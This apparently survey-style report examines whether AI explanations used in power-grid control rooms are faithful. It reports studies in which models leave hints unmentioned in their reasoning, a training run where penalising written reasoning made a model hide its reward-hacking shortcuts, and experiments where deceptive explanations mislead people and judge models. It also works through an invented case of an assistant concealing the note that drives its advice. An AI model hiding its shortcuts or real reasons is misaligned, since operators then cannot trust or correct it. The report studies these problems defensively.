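According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a disclosure rate of only 25% in an earlier study, and DeepSeek-R1 had one of 39%. Young repeated this kind of test on 12 newer and older models whose weights anyone can download, using 498 multiple-choice questions and six kinds of hint. Disclosure rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Differences between the two studies may explain part of DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale's improvement over DeepSeek-R1.

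Models also acknowledged some kinds of hints less often than others. The two lowest rates were 35.5% for consistency hints, which point to an answer given earlier, and 53.9% for sycophancy hints, which appeal to someone's opinion. Both influences are common in a control room, where an assistant may see the last shift's decision or a supervisor's preference.

These tests are weakened by the fact that a language model can give different answers to the same question. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that a single run is therefore not definitive evidence of faithfulness. Young's 41,832 runs amount to one per model, question and condition (12 × 498 × 7, counting the version without a hint). Some answers may have changed by chance and not because of the hint, in which case the reasoning had no influence to disclose. Repeating each question would show how often answers change by chance.

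An operator may also see only the final answer, not the chain of thought. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines the two separately and checks whether both mention the same influence. A utility should make the same distinction when a supplier quotes a disclosure rate, because a disclosure that appears only in the hidden reasoning does not help the operator.

Training can make omissions more common. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts, meaning getting a high score without doing the task properly, accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the report as finding that words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent while signs of shortcuts in the solutions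 increased by 26%, so anyone monitoring only the text would have thought the problem was shrinking.

If those signs are a good measure of how many shortcuts the model took, the number it left unmentioned roughly quadrupled. At the start, it left about 11 of every 100 shortcuts unmentioned. By the end, there were 126 shortcuts for every 100 at the start, and it left about 46 of them unmentioned. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer reached the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at about the same rate, which suggests the penalty caused the change. The run was small and not part of any production model, so the figures do not describe Gemini 4 Argon itself.

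A utility could create similar pressure by training an assistant on operators' ratings of its explanations. If operators gave low ratings when the assistant admitted copying the previous shift, it might learn to omit the admission while still copying.

### When written reasoning is informative

Hint tests mostly use questions that a model can answer without writing anything down, so they may be a poor guide to harder tasks. Each piece of text a language model produces becomes part of the input for the next, so the model can use written steps as scratch paper. If a calculation is too long for the model to do without them, the intermediate results have to appear in the text, where a reader can check them. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham and colleagues proposed testing this dependence by cutting the reasoning short or inserting a mistake, then checking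 whether the answer changes.

This is a good argument for reading the reasoning on long calculations, but it applies less well to grid assistants, because the solver does the long calculation. The language model may only have to choose among three options, which it could easily do without writing anything down. Using a solver makes the numbers much more reliable, but it also removes the part of the task that would have required written reasoning.

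A language model can't work out the flows on a large network after an outage without a solver, so the log of its solver runs shows which results it had when it made its recommendation. If the explanation ranks one option above another but the log contains no run for the second, the comparison has no basis.

Explanations can also be informative without being complete. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether a model's explanation helps an observer predict its answers to similar questions. They used 7,000 pairs of cases on subjects such as heart disease, employee turnover and moral dilemmas. In most of them, the second case differed from the first in no more than two features. Five other language models predicted the answer to the second case, with and without the explanation of the first. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that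 the explanation achieved:

$$\text{gain}=\frac{A_{\text{with}}-A_{\text{without}}}{1-A_{\text{without}}}$$

Here *A* is the proportion of correct predictions. The gain is 1 if the explanation makes every prediction correct, 0 if it makes no difference, and negative if it makes the predictions worse. All 18 models had a positive gain, from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanation was also more useful than one by another model that had given the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. This is a reason to have assistants explain their own choices rather than use a second model to explain them.

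However, between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, and said it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved into the men. None of the data came from engineering, and newer models have since replaced the ones in the study, so the percentages may not apply to a grid assistant, although the method would.

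### Four tests on an invented contingency

The following case is invented, including all its results. A storm has taken a line out of service, and line 7 is now at 112% of its limit. An assistant uses a solver to compare two ways of redirecting the power:

| Option | Load on line 7 | Lowest voltage, as a share of normal |
|---|---|---|
| Open line 9 | 91% | 96% |
| Open line 14 | 94% | 98% |

The assistant recommends opening line 9 "because it leaves the most room on line 7". The request also included a note from the previous shift, which had opened line 9 during a similar outage. The explanation does not mention the note.

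**The engineer should check each number against the solver log.** Here the figures of 112%, 91% and 94% all match. The engineer should also read the log for anything the text omits, such as a broken limit or another option the assistant tried. In this case both options keep voltages within their limits, but the text doesn't mention that line 14 gives the better voltage, which a check of its numbers would not have revealed.

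The engineer tests the stated reason by changing it. If the assistant recommended opening line 9 because that leaves more room on line 7, it should switch to line 14 when opening line 14 leaves more room. The engineer moves 15 MW of demand from one substation to another and runs the solver again. Line 7 would now be at 95% with line 9 open and at 90% with line 14 open. Typing new percentages into the log would have been quicker but could have created a state that no real grid could be in. Because answers vary between runs, the engineer asks the assistant 20 times, and it still recommends line 9 in 18 of them.

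**Change an unstated factor.** The engineer removes the previous shift's note and repeats both versions of the case. The table shows how often the assistant recommends line 9:

| | With the note | Without the note |
|---|---|---|
| Line 9 leaves more room | 19 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Line 14 leaves more room | 18 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

The assistant recommends line 9 whichever option leaves more room when the note is present, but mostly follows its stated reason when the note is removed. In the original case, either the note or the stated reason is enough to produce the recommendation, so removing only the note changes almost nothing. An engineer who ran only that test would wrongly conclude that the note didn't matter. Detecting its influence requires testing the removal of the note together with a change in which option leaves more room.

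**Ask whether a reader can predict the advice.** The engineer prepares 20 new cases that include the same kind of note, and asks a colleague to predict the assistant's recommendation in each. The colleague gets 15 right after seeing only the original recommendation. Another colleague, who has also read the explanation, expects the assistant to choose whichever option leaves more room and gets 12 right. The gain is

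$$\frac{0.60-0.75}{1-0.75}=-0.6$$

so the explanation made the predictions worse. With only 20 cases and two people, chance could account for the difference, and a real test would need more of both. A second language model could make the predictions more cheaply. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) gives such a model a useful instruction, which is to predict what the first model will answer even if that answer is wrong. People need the same instruction, because an engineer will naturally predict the correct action.

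At Grid-Mind's average of 16 seconds and a fifth of a cent per request, the 80 runs in the table would take about 21 minutes and cost 16 cents. That is too slow during an emergency, but easily fast enough before a utility adopts an assistant or when it investigates an incident.

The tests can only detect an influence if someone thinks to vary it. Besides notes from earlier shifts, an engineer could vary the order of the options, the operator's stated preference and the wording of the request. A new version of the language model could respond differently to any of these, so the utility would have to repeat the tests after each update.

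Asking an assistant what would have changed its advice is a good way to find changes to try, but the engineer still has to try them. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) tested whether the changes that models suggested really changed their decisions. Larger models did better, but guiding the models with a rationale made their suggestions look more like a person's and less faithful.

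### Tying the text to the solver's output

Most designers of grid assistants have concentrated on stopping invented numbers. Rojas and colleagues propose that an assistant should report a number only if it comes from a trusted tool and passes a check. They score a report by comparing each number in it with the corresponding tool output:

$$\text{Faith}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbf{1}\big[\,|r_k-z_k|\le\epsilon_k\,\big]$$

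*K* is the number of figures in the report, *r* is a reported figure, *z* is the tool's figure and *ε* is the allowed rounding error. Rojas and colleagues call this score faithfulness, but it measures how accurately the report copies the tool's figures and ignores anything the report leaves out. In one of their examples, three buses have voltages above the limit, at 106.2%, 107.0% and 109.0% of normal. A report that omitted the bus at 109.0% would still score a perfect 1 if its other figures matched the tool's.

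Grid-Mind has a looser check. Software scans the answer for figures in megawatts and similar units, and adds a warning if the assistant gave such figures without calling an analytical tool in that turn. A single call prevents the warning, so an assistant could run a power flow and then invent a connection limit in the same answer. For questions about how much power a bus can take, a stricter rule sends the request straight to the solver. Shamseldein tested two language models without these protections on eight capacity questions each. Neither invented a number, so the test couldn't show whether the protections help.

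Even copying every number correctly would not explain why one option was chosen over the others. In the invented case, the assistant could have used correct numbers from the same log to justify either choice, citing the load on line 7 for line 9 or the voltage for line 14. With more options and criteria, almost any choice will be best on some criterion, and a language model can find that criterion after the choice has been made. The sentences that Raval and colleagues collected show how easily this happens, since they cited correct figures to justify actions that went in the wrong direction.

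Shamseldein encourages Grid-Mind's language model to add engineering judgement to the solver's numbers, for example by describing a margin of −2.1% as "relatively mild". That wording is reassuring, even though a negative margin means that the grid is beyond its limit.

A more reliable design has ordinary code make the choice instead of the language model. If the code picks the option that leaves the most spare capacity on the heaviest-loaded line, that rule is the reason for the choice, and the assistant only has to report it. Grid-Mind's connection studies work this way, since the code that rejects a request also returns the check that failed. Software could compare the assistant's written reason with that record, just as it compares numbers. The utility would have to decide in advance how to weigh overloads against voltages, a decision GridMind leaves to the language model, but engineers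 could then examine and correct the weighting.

In *Fine-Tuning LLMs to Generate Economical and Reliable Actions for the Power Grid* (Chehade and Zhu, 2026), a language model suggests which lines to open when a utility has shut down others to prevent wildfires. It returns a short list of lines with no explanation. Software checks that each line is available and that the list does not exceed the permitted number, and a solver can then test the plan. Before the model was fine-tuned for this task, the solver found no workable grid state for half of its plans. Fine-tuning reduced the failures to less than 10%. The operator learns what a plan would do to the grid but not why the model chose it. A utility that wants an assistant to argue for its choice could require the best alternative to be checked and tested in the same way, with the solver's figures shown for both, so that the operator can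 compare them without relying on the stated reason.

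## Whether people notice a false explanation

An operator can check an explanation by running a solver or looking in the tank, but has to doubt it first, and a well-written false explanation gives little reason to. Most experiments on whether people notice false explanations have tested members of the public, using film reviews, news headlines or exam questions. A few have tested pilots and nurses.

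### Reversed labels on film reviews

Schneider, Meske and Vlachos (2020), in *Deceptive AI Explanations*, used a neural network that labels film reviews as positive or negative and highlights the words that support its label. For each review, they chose at random whether to show the network's real label and highlights, or the opposite label with the words that best supported it. They recruited 200 people online, showed each person 25 reviews, and asked how much they agreed that each label was correct, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Removing people who rushed or always gave the same answer left 140 people and 3,500 answers.

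Average agreement was 3.74 for the real labels and 3.58 for the reversed ones. The difference is statistically significant, and Schneider and colleagues conclude that people can detect deception collectively. But a control room has only a handful of staff, and a gap of 0.16 points is too small to help an individual operator. The network was wrong about 13% of reviews, so reversing its label sometimes produced the right one. Correcting for this would widen the gap only to about 0.22 points.

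Anyone who read the review could tell without the AI whether its writer liked the film, yet the average response to a reversed label was closer to "agree" than to "disagree". The highlights may have persuaded people, or people may have skimmed the reviews. The experiment can't separate these explanations because no group saw the labels without highlights.

The experiment also didn't test people on a correct label with false highlights, which would be the closest match to an alarm that correctly reports an attack but names the wrong sensor. (The paper's diagram uses its code for the reversed labels to mean exactly this case, but the printed example shows a reversed label.)

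### Software that looks for altered highlights

Schneider and colleagues tested false highlights on software. They altered explanations by deleting certain words or by multiplying every word's score by a random factor.

The detector with domain knowledge was trained on examples labelled as honest or deceptive. It was right more than 90% of the time when the alterations were large, but rarely more than 60% of the time when they were very small, compared with 50% for guessing. It often still beat guessing when 32% of the training labels were wrong.

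Without labelled examples, they trained 35 stand-in networks to imitate the suspect model's decisions and calculated honest explanations for each. If the suspect model's explanations lay much further from the average than the stand-ins' did, the software flagged them. It reliably caught even small omissions. It also caught every deceptive model when the random factors ranged from 0.2 to 1.8, but narrower ranges let some through. (The paper's printed formula for the normal spread is too small by a factor of about six. Anyone who used it as printed would flag most honest models.)

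The weakness of this method is that honest models also disagree with one another. For random factors between 1 − *k* and 1 + *k*, detection is difficult when

$$\sum_i (a_i-m_i)^2\;\gg\;\frac{k^2}{3}\sum_i a_i^2$$

Here *a* is an input's honest score and *m* is its average score among the stand-ins. The left side is the ordinary disagreement between models, and the right side is the distortion the deceiver added. An auditor who knows little about the suspect model has to use a wide variety of stand-ins, which makes the left side larger.

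Squaring the differences also makes it easier to hide influence that is spread over several inputs. If the stand-ins agree with the honest scores, hiding one input with a score of 2 leaves a discrepancy of 4, while hiding two inputs with scores of 1 leaves a discrepancy of only 2. A supplier who wanted to hide a load-shedding tool's use of income could therefore leave a smaller discrepancy by spreading income's influence over several related inputs.

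People cannot detect some lies without domain knowledge. Schneider and colleagues give the example of a system that always labels cats as dogs and dogs as cats, with explanations that fit the false labels. Only someone who knows what a cat looks like could tell that the labels are wrong. A utility would soon notice if a tool labeled every stable grid unstable, because it could compare the tool's output with its own records and simulations.

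### When a language model argues for a false answer

*Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) measured how much more a wrong answer sways people when it comes with an explanation. In the study, 589 people rated 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, an AI system labelled the headline true or false, and the person could revise the rating. About half the labels were wrong. For 300 participants, each label came with a reason, which the researchers had generated by prompting the language model GPT-3 to complete the sentence "This is true because" or "This is false because".

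| Effect on the rating | False headlines | True headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong label alone | +0.71 | −1.72 |
| Added by a deceptive explanation | +0.32 | −0.72 |
| Total | +1.03 | −2.44 |

The wrong label caused most of the shift in people's ratings, and adding the explanation increased the label's effect by a little under half. These effects appear to be measured against the ratings people gave after correct labels, since everyone received some AI feedback. If so, the shift from a person's own first rating would be smaller.

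Danry and colleagues also found that deceptive explanations changed ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. This comparison was not part of their registered plan, and the difference may not mean that deceptive explanations are more persuasive. Someone who already rates a true headline at 4 can move up by only one point after an honest explanation, but down by three after a deceptive one.

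Reflective thinking did not reliably protect people from deceptive feedback. The researchers measured reflective thinking with three puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong, and scores made no significant difference to how much the feedback changed people's beliefs. With only three puzzles, the test could have missed a modest benefit. People who trusted AI less were somewhat less swayed by a wrong label given without an explanation, but trust did not significantly change the extra effect of an explanation. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline were slightly more likely to believe it after a deceptive explanation.

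An explanation is logically valid if its truth would guarantee the truth of the label. Belief in false headlines was 0.35 points lower after invalid explanations than after valid ones. If the two kinds were equally common, this implies that a valid explanation added about 0.5 points to the effect of the label and an invalid one about 0.15. Validity made no significant difference for true headlines.

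Training in logic would therefore help people catch only some false explanations. "The pump is running, so the level sensor has failed" is invalid, and a careful operator might notice. "The level has not changed for ten minutes with the inlet open and the outlet closed, so the sensor has failed or the tank is leaking" is valid, and if the outlet is really open, the operator can find the mistake only by checking the outlet. Newer language models are also much better than GPT-3 at writing coherent arguments.

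An earlier version of the paper, *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI* (2024), reports on 1,192 people because it includes about 600 who judged trivia. Its effect sizes for headlines are the same, so the two versions count as one result. The trivia data look unreliable. In one printed example, the statement "The black box in a plane is black" is treated as true, and the correct explanation that the box is bright orange is labeled deceptive.

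No direct replication appears to exist, but a medical experiment found a similar effect. DHInsights, a health publication, reports that a wrong AI diagnosis lowered participants' accuracy by 14.6% without an explanation and by 21.1% with one from a language model. A correct diagnosis with an explanation raised accuracy by 13.4%. The explanations made people follow the AI more closely whether or not it was right.

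A second language model asked to judge the explanation may also be misled. In *An Assessment of Model-on-Model Deception* (Heitkoetter, Gerovitch and Newhouse, 2024), GPT-3.5's accuracy at marking answers right or wrong fell from nearly 70% to 20% when it read deceptive explanations. The models tested are long out of date, so a utility would have to repeat the test on the model it planned to use.

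### Pilots, nurses and a simulated plant

No published experiment appears to have measured how many deliberately false explanations are noticed by operators in power grids, process plants, nuclear stations, air traffic control or railways. The practitioners who rated lists of suspect components for water-plant alarms judged how useful the lists were, not whether a particular list was wrong.

The closest evidence comes from airline pilots. Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, put 32 professional pilots in a flight simulator with four versions of a tool for choosing where to divert. In one scenario, a power cut closed Hamburg airport about an hour before landing, and the tool recommended Hanover. This was sensible, except that all the other flights bound for Hamburg might divert there too. The tool did not account for traffic, and the researchers had told the pilots that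 it ignored anything not in its table.

| Version of the tool | Pilots who chose Hanover without considering traffic |
|---|---|
| Airport data only | 1 of 8 |
| Recommendations, with problems highlighted | 6 of 8 |
| Highlights during the whole flight, no recommendations | 4 of 8 |
| Highlights during the whole flight, plus recommendations | 3 of 8 |

Only the difference between one pilot and six is statistically significant, and with eight pilots in each group its true size is very uncertain. With highlights alone, the tool marked slightly wet runways in red, including those at Berlin, which was a better choice than Hanover. The pilots knew that the water was harmless, but many found the red hard to ignore, so the highlights drew attention to the wrong thing even though each one was accurate.

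Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes a larger experiment by Morey, Rayo and Woods, with 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. The participants rated their concern for ten patients, with or without an AI prediction of an emergency and AI notes on the relevant data. Accurate predictions improved their performance by 50% to 60%. The most inaccurate predictions reduced it by more than 100%, even when the notes on the same screen did not support them. The prediction appeared as a solid red bar, and Rayo said its effect "roundly overwhelmed" that of the notes.

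This differs from the headline experiment, where explanations clearly added to the harm. In both, a wrong answer from the AI did considerable damage even without an explanation, so a utility that tested only its tool's explanations would miss much of the risk.

*Managing the unexpected* (2025) describes a study of four groups of 23 people, mostly chemical engineering students, in a simulated control room for a formaldehyde plant. The groups received different amounts of help, and one had AI support. Comparing them can show whether AI support improves their work, but no group received deliberately false explanations.

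### How far lay results carry over

Expertise may not protect operators from false explanations, even though they know their systems far better than the public knows the news and are accountable for the result. *AI Knows Best* (2025) compared trained tutors with members of the public on tutoring decisions. When the AI gave only a wrong label, tutors were wrong 66% of the time and the public 75.5%. When the AI gave only its reasoning, the groups did not differ significantly. They also did not differ significantly without AI help, so the tutors' advantage with the bare label may have come more from scepticism about the AI than from greater knowledge.

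The pilots show that professional training does not prevent over-reliance, and people who only thought they were knowledgeable did no better with the headlines. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) also draws on earlier studies in which people over-relied more when tasks were harder and explanations more elaborate. An operator using a language-model assistant in a grid emergency is likely to face both conditions.

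The results from lay participants probably indicate the direction of the effect in grid operators, but not reliably its size. Operators can consult simulations and colleagues, which most of the experiments did not allow. But the experiments often made half of the AI's answers wrong, which should make participants more suspicious than an operator whose tool has been right for months.

### Changing what the operator sees

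Asking operators for their own judgement first may not be enough to protect them. Everyone in the headline experiment gave a rating first, and the deceptive feedback still moved them. With no comparison group, the experiment can't show whether rating first helped a little. Of the eight pilots who saw only recommendations, five started from the tool's suggestions, and none of those five thought of the traffic at Hanover. The other three worked out their own options, and two of them thought of it. The pilots chose how to work, though, so this difference may only reflect how careful they already were. Danry and colleagues also cite an experiment on food choices in which limiting access to the AI's advice reduced over-reliance, but people found it more demanding.

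Some evidence supports showing people how uncertain the AI is. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), displaying the AI's confidence made people follow it more when it was right and less when it was wrong, while written explanations hardly changed their reliance. This works only if the AI's confidence is lower when it is wrong. The confidence score also applies to the AI's answer, not its explanation, so it would still look normal if an intruder changed only the explanation of an alert.

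Contradicting evidence did not help the nurses when it appeared beside a red bar. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) presented such evidence in words in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. They asked high-school graduates to judge a language model's answers to difficult science questions. Half of the answers were wrong, and participants earned a bonus for each correct judgement. Each group had 25 people.

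| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

Palod and colleagues' figures don't support their conclusion that only the two-sided explanation improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. People did this equally well with the full reasoning, and the summary also raised acceptance of right answers while lowering acceptance of wrong ones. People shown the two-sided explanation accepted about 57% of answers, roughly the same share as people shown no explanation, but more of the answers they accepted were right. They were about seven points less likely to accept an answer,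 whether right or wrong, than people shown the full reasoning. Some reluctance was useful, because people accepted too many answers. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* lists accepting more of a system's answers than it gets right as one sign of excessive reliance. The model here was right half the time, and every group accepted at least 57% of its answers.

The value of that reluctance depends on how much harm rejecting good advice does. Suppose a grid assistant makes 1,000 recommendations, 50 of them wrong, and operators behave like these graduates. With two-sided explanations instead of the full reasoning, they would accept three or four fewer wrong recommendations and reject about 70 more correct ones. That is worthwhile if a rejection only means running the solver again, but it may not be if it means ignoring a timely warning.

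The advantage may also be due to chance. A study would need about 730 wrong answers per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true drop from 54.2% to 46.9%, and this one had about 100. On questions that people said they could answer at once, accuracy was 80% with no explanation but 61.5% with arguments on both sides. Those figures are based on very few answers, but they are a reason to test two-sided explanations on experienced operators before using them in a control room.

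Training with planted false explanations remains a proposal. Danry and colleagues suggest that an AI system could test its users this way and teach those who fail, but they did not try it. A simulator would be the sensible place for this training, because a planted explanation on a live grid could lead to a real switching mistake. The exercise should also include correct explanations and count how often staff reject them, because otherwise someone who rejected everything would get a perfect score. False explanations should be rare in at least some sessions, since spotting one in every two is a different skill from spotting one in several hundred.

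### The time it takes to check

A control room can't investigate every explanation. If it handles 200 alerts a day and each check takes five minutes, checking them all would take nearly 17 hours. One pilot in the simulator study worried that anyone who wanted to question the computer and also use all its information would "need ages to figure it all out". The decision times partly support this. In the heart attack scenario, pilots who saw only recommendations were no faster than those without AI, who could quickly check the nearest airport. They also tended to be slower than pilots who had also used the tool during normal flight. Zhang and colleagues think this is because the less prepared pilots had to verify the recommendation first.

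Most explanations don't need to be checked before anyone acts, because nobody will take a risky action based on them. If ten of the 200 alerts lead to switching or to shutting down equipment, checking those ten explanations takes 50 minutes over a day. Staff can check the rest when they are less busy.

Grid operators already do much of this checking. *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (Marot, Rozier and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the French grid operator RTE, reports that staff mostly look for remedies by hand and validate their decisions in a simulation tool. Doing the same with an AI's recommendations would add little work, but staff may stop doing it. The paper warns that persuasive recommendations could lead operators to rely on the system and gradually lose their expertise. A simulation tests the action and not the stated reason, but it would at least stop a false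 reason from leading straight to an unsafe switching operation.

People can do some checking before an emergency. In the heart-attack scenario, pilots who could study nearby airports during normal flight before receiving a recommendation decided 82 seconds faster than those who received only the recommendation. The statistical evidence is weak (*p* = 0.07), but the effect is plausible because many had already settled on the recommended airport. Grid operators could likewise use day-ahead forecasts to test an assistant's advice on the most likely outages, though this would help less with unexpected outages. The pilots had mostly prepared for an urgent landing, and their plans were little use when Hamburg closed.

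More time alone would not be enough. The pilots bound for Hamburg were under no time pressure, and six of the eight who saw only recommendations still chose Hanover without considering the traffic.

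## Legal duties and official guidance on explanations in critical infrastructure

Control-room staff have time to check only a few explanations, so it matters whether the law requires anyone else to check them first. The European Union's AI Act comes closest to requiring this. It sets duties for suppliers of "high-risk" AI systems, but those duties have not yet taken effect, and none requires evidence that an explanation is faithful. In the United States, the main official guidance on AI in industrial control is voluntary.

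### Which systems count as high-risk

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III* includes, among the high-risk uses listed in the Act, AI intended as a "safety component" in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. Use by a utility does not by itself make an AI system high-risk.

Amendments known as the Digital Omnibus clarified that term in July 2026. According to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. The supplier sets the intended purpose through its instructions, sales material and technical documents, so it has considerable influence over whether the duties apply.

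The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page gives draft examples:

| Sector | High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Detecting anomalies to support decisions on grid stability or shutdown | Warning the control centre of a likely outage, as one of several precautions |
| Water | A pressure sensor that uses AI | No example |
| Gas | No example | Predicting when a pipeline needs maintenance |
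| Heating | No example | Robots that patrol a heating plant |
| Road traffic | Adjusting traffic lights | Analysing traffic flow without changing any signals |
| Digital infrastructure | Controlling fire alarms in a cloud computing centre | Predicting the load on a network |

The two electricity examples are hard to tell apart because an outage warning also supports decisions about stability. The Commission correctly argues that a false warning would not cause an outage, but a missed warning could let one happen, and so could a correct warning that names the wrong generator.

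Other examples are just as debatable. The Commission excludes a system that forecasts grid imbalances because it sees no direct link to harm, although it accepts that errors could affect grid stability. Yet it includes a live translation tool for transport control centres. It also excludes a grid anomaly detector whose results a human operator checks. That example is hard to reconcile with the law firm Addleshaw Goddard's reading of the draft guidelines, which is that human involvement does not by itself take a system out of the high-risk class. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) appeared in May, before the new definition became law, so which systems count as high-risk may still change.

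Intrusion detectors for grid networks fall outside the class if they serve only cybersecurity and run separately from the control systems. Articles 13 and 14 would then not protect against an intruder who manipulates the explanation of an alert.

### What suppliers must provide

Article 13 covers what a supplier must tell the organisation that uses a high-risk system. According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, the system must be transparent enough for users to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Its instructions must be "concise, complete, correct and clear" and state the system's accuracy and how the supplier measured it.

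The wording on explanations is weaker. The supplier must describe the system's ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output, but only "where applicable", so a tool that gives no explanations can apparently comply. A supplier whose tool displays SHAP charts can meet this requirement by describing the charts, whether or not they accurately show how the model produced its output.

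A more promising provision requires the supplier to disclose any known or foreseeable circumstance of use that may create a risk to health and safety. A supplier who knows that its attributions fail near the stability limit should surely have to disclose that. Even a supplier who never tested them would find it hard to call the risk unforeseeable, because researchers have documented so many failures of SHAP and similar methods.

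Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that people can oversee it effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, these people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, override it and stop it safely. They must also be able to "correctly interpret" its output, taking into account the interpretation tools available.

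A regulator could argue that faithfulness is an implied duty, because nobody can correctly interpret a warning whose explanation names the wrong cause. The supplier could reply that the output is the warning, not the explanation, and that operators understood the warning. The article also qualifies the whole list with "as appropriate and proportionate". The regulator has the better argument, but the article contains no test that would settle the dispute.

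*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists correct interpretation as one of Article 14's key requirements. An inspector could check this by reading the training manual or by showing operators true and false explanations in a simulator. Only the simulator test would show whether operators can tell them apart. The flight-simulator experiment with pilots suggested that knowing a tool's limits is weak protection.

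### No right to an explanation for customers

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of certain decisions that seriously affect them. This right does not cover the critical infrastructure systems listed under point 2 of Annex III, according to the European Commission's *Article 86* page. If a utility cuts a household's power based on the output of a load-shedding tool, the household therefore cannot use Article 86 to ask what part the AI played, although a rejected loan applicant can use it to ask a bank.

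EU data protection law also contains a right to an explanation, and AlgoSoc notes that Article 86 applies only where that right does not. But the data protection right concerns automated decisions about individuals, so it is unlikely to help when a human operator disconnects a whole district.

The exclusion removes one way of catching a false explanation. If customers had a right to reasons, they could compare them and find contradictions like the one between districts A and C in the load-shedding example. Articles 13 and 14 still apply to infrastructure, but the information they require goes to the utility, not its customers.

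### When the duties begin

The high-risk duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026. The Omnibus took effect six days earlier and postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. This date covers the infrastructure systems in Annex III. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives August 2028 for AI in regulated products, which comes under Annex I.

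*High-risk AI systems*, a guide from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, says that the Act covers systems already in service only if their design later changes significantly. The guide uses the original cut-off of August 2026, which has presumably moved with the start date. If so, a stability tool that a utility installs in mid-2027 might never have to meet Articles 13 and 14.

### Guidance and orders in the United States

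In December 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies, six of them from other countries, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the systems that monitor and control physical equipment. Every action in the guidance is voluntary, according to its disclaimer.

The agencies' guidance advises operators to ask for clear documentation of how an AI system reaches its decisions. But it says it is "an open question" whether explanation tools are adequate for operational technology, a doubt that does not appear in Articles 13 and 14. It lists a lack of explainability as a risk but has no separate entry for false explanations. Its closest warning is that AI can fabricate plausible but false answers, and for this reason the agencies conclude that language models "almost certainly should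 not" make safety decisions.

Much of the guidance would be useful even if every AI explanation were wrong. It advises operators to test AI away from live equipment, log its inputs and outputs, train staff to check it against other sensors, and set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems. CISA also recommends that suppliers disclose any sign that their AI can give improper advice. A utility could make this binding on a supplier by writing it into their contract, and could define improper advice to include false explanations.

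The guidance refers operators to the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency. That framework is also voluntary and is not specific to infrastructure. NERC, the North American grid reliability organisation, writes binding standards, which take effect in the United States once federal regulators approve them. One requires transmission operators to assess the state of their grid at least every 30 minutes. No NERC standard appears to require evidence that an AI explanation is faithful.

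New York has issued its own binding order on utilities' use of AI. The order only opens an inquiry, although *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’* (Walton, 2026) presents it as an audit. The "growing dependency" is a concern that regulators raised about utilities at the start, not a finding from examining them. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* reports that the order of 17 September gave electric, gas and water utilities 60 days to list every use of AI in their operations and disclose their policies for it. The state's Public Service Commission will compare those policies with accepted governance frameworks. Utilities will also have to report on their AI twice a year, according to The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026).

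The commission's concerns include hallucinations, poor transparency and "functional brittleness". The uses reported so far include predicting outages, finding grid capacity for large customers and analysing drone images of vegetation. A regulator needs an inventory to know which tools to ask about, but an inventory does not test any explanation.

None of these documents requires a supplier or utility to show that an explanation is faithful. They differ in legal force and in how close they come:

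| Document | Legal force | Closest provision |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 13 | Binding from 2 December 2027 | Correct instructions and disclosure of foreseeable risks |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Binding from 2 December 2027 | Staff must be able to interpret the output correctly |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Excludes critical infrastructure | None |
| CISA guidance | Voluntary | Suppliers should disclose signs of improper advice |
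| NIST framework | Voluntary | General advice on managing AI risks |
| NERC standards | Binding on grid operators | Regular assessment of the grid itself |
| New York order | Binding on the state's utilities | Disclosure of AI uses and policies |

### A stability tool that names the wrong generator

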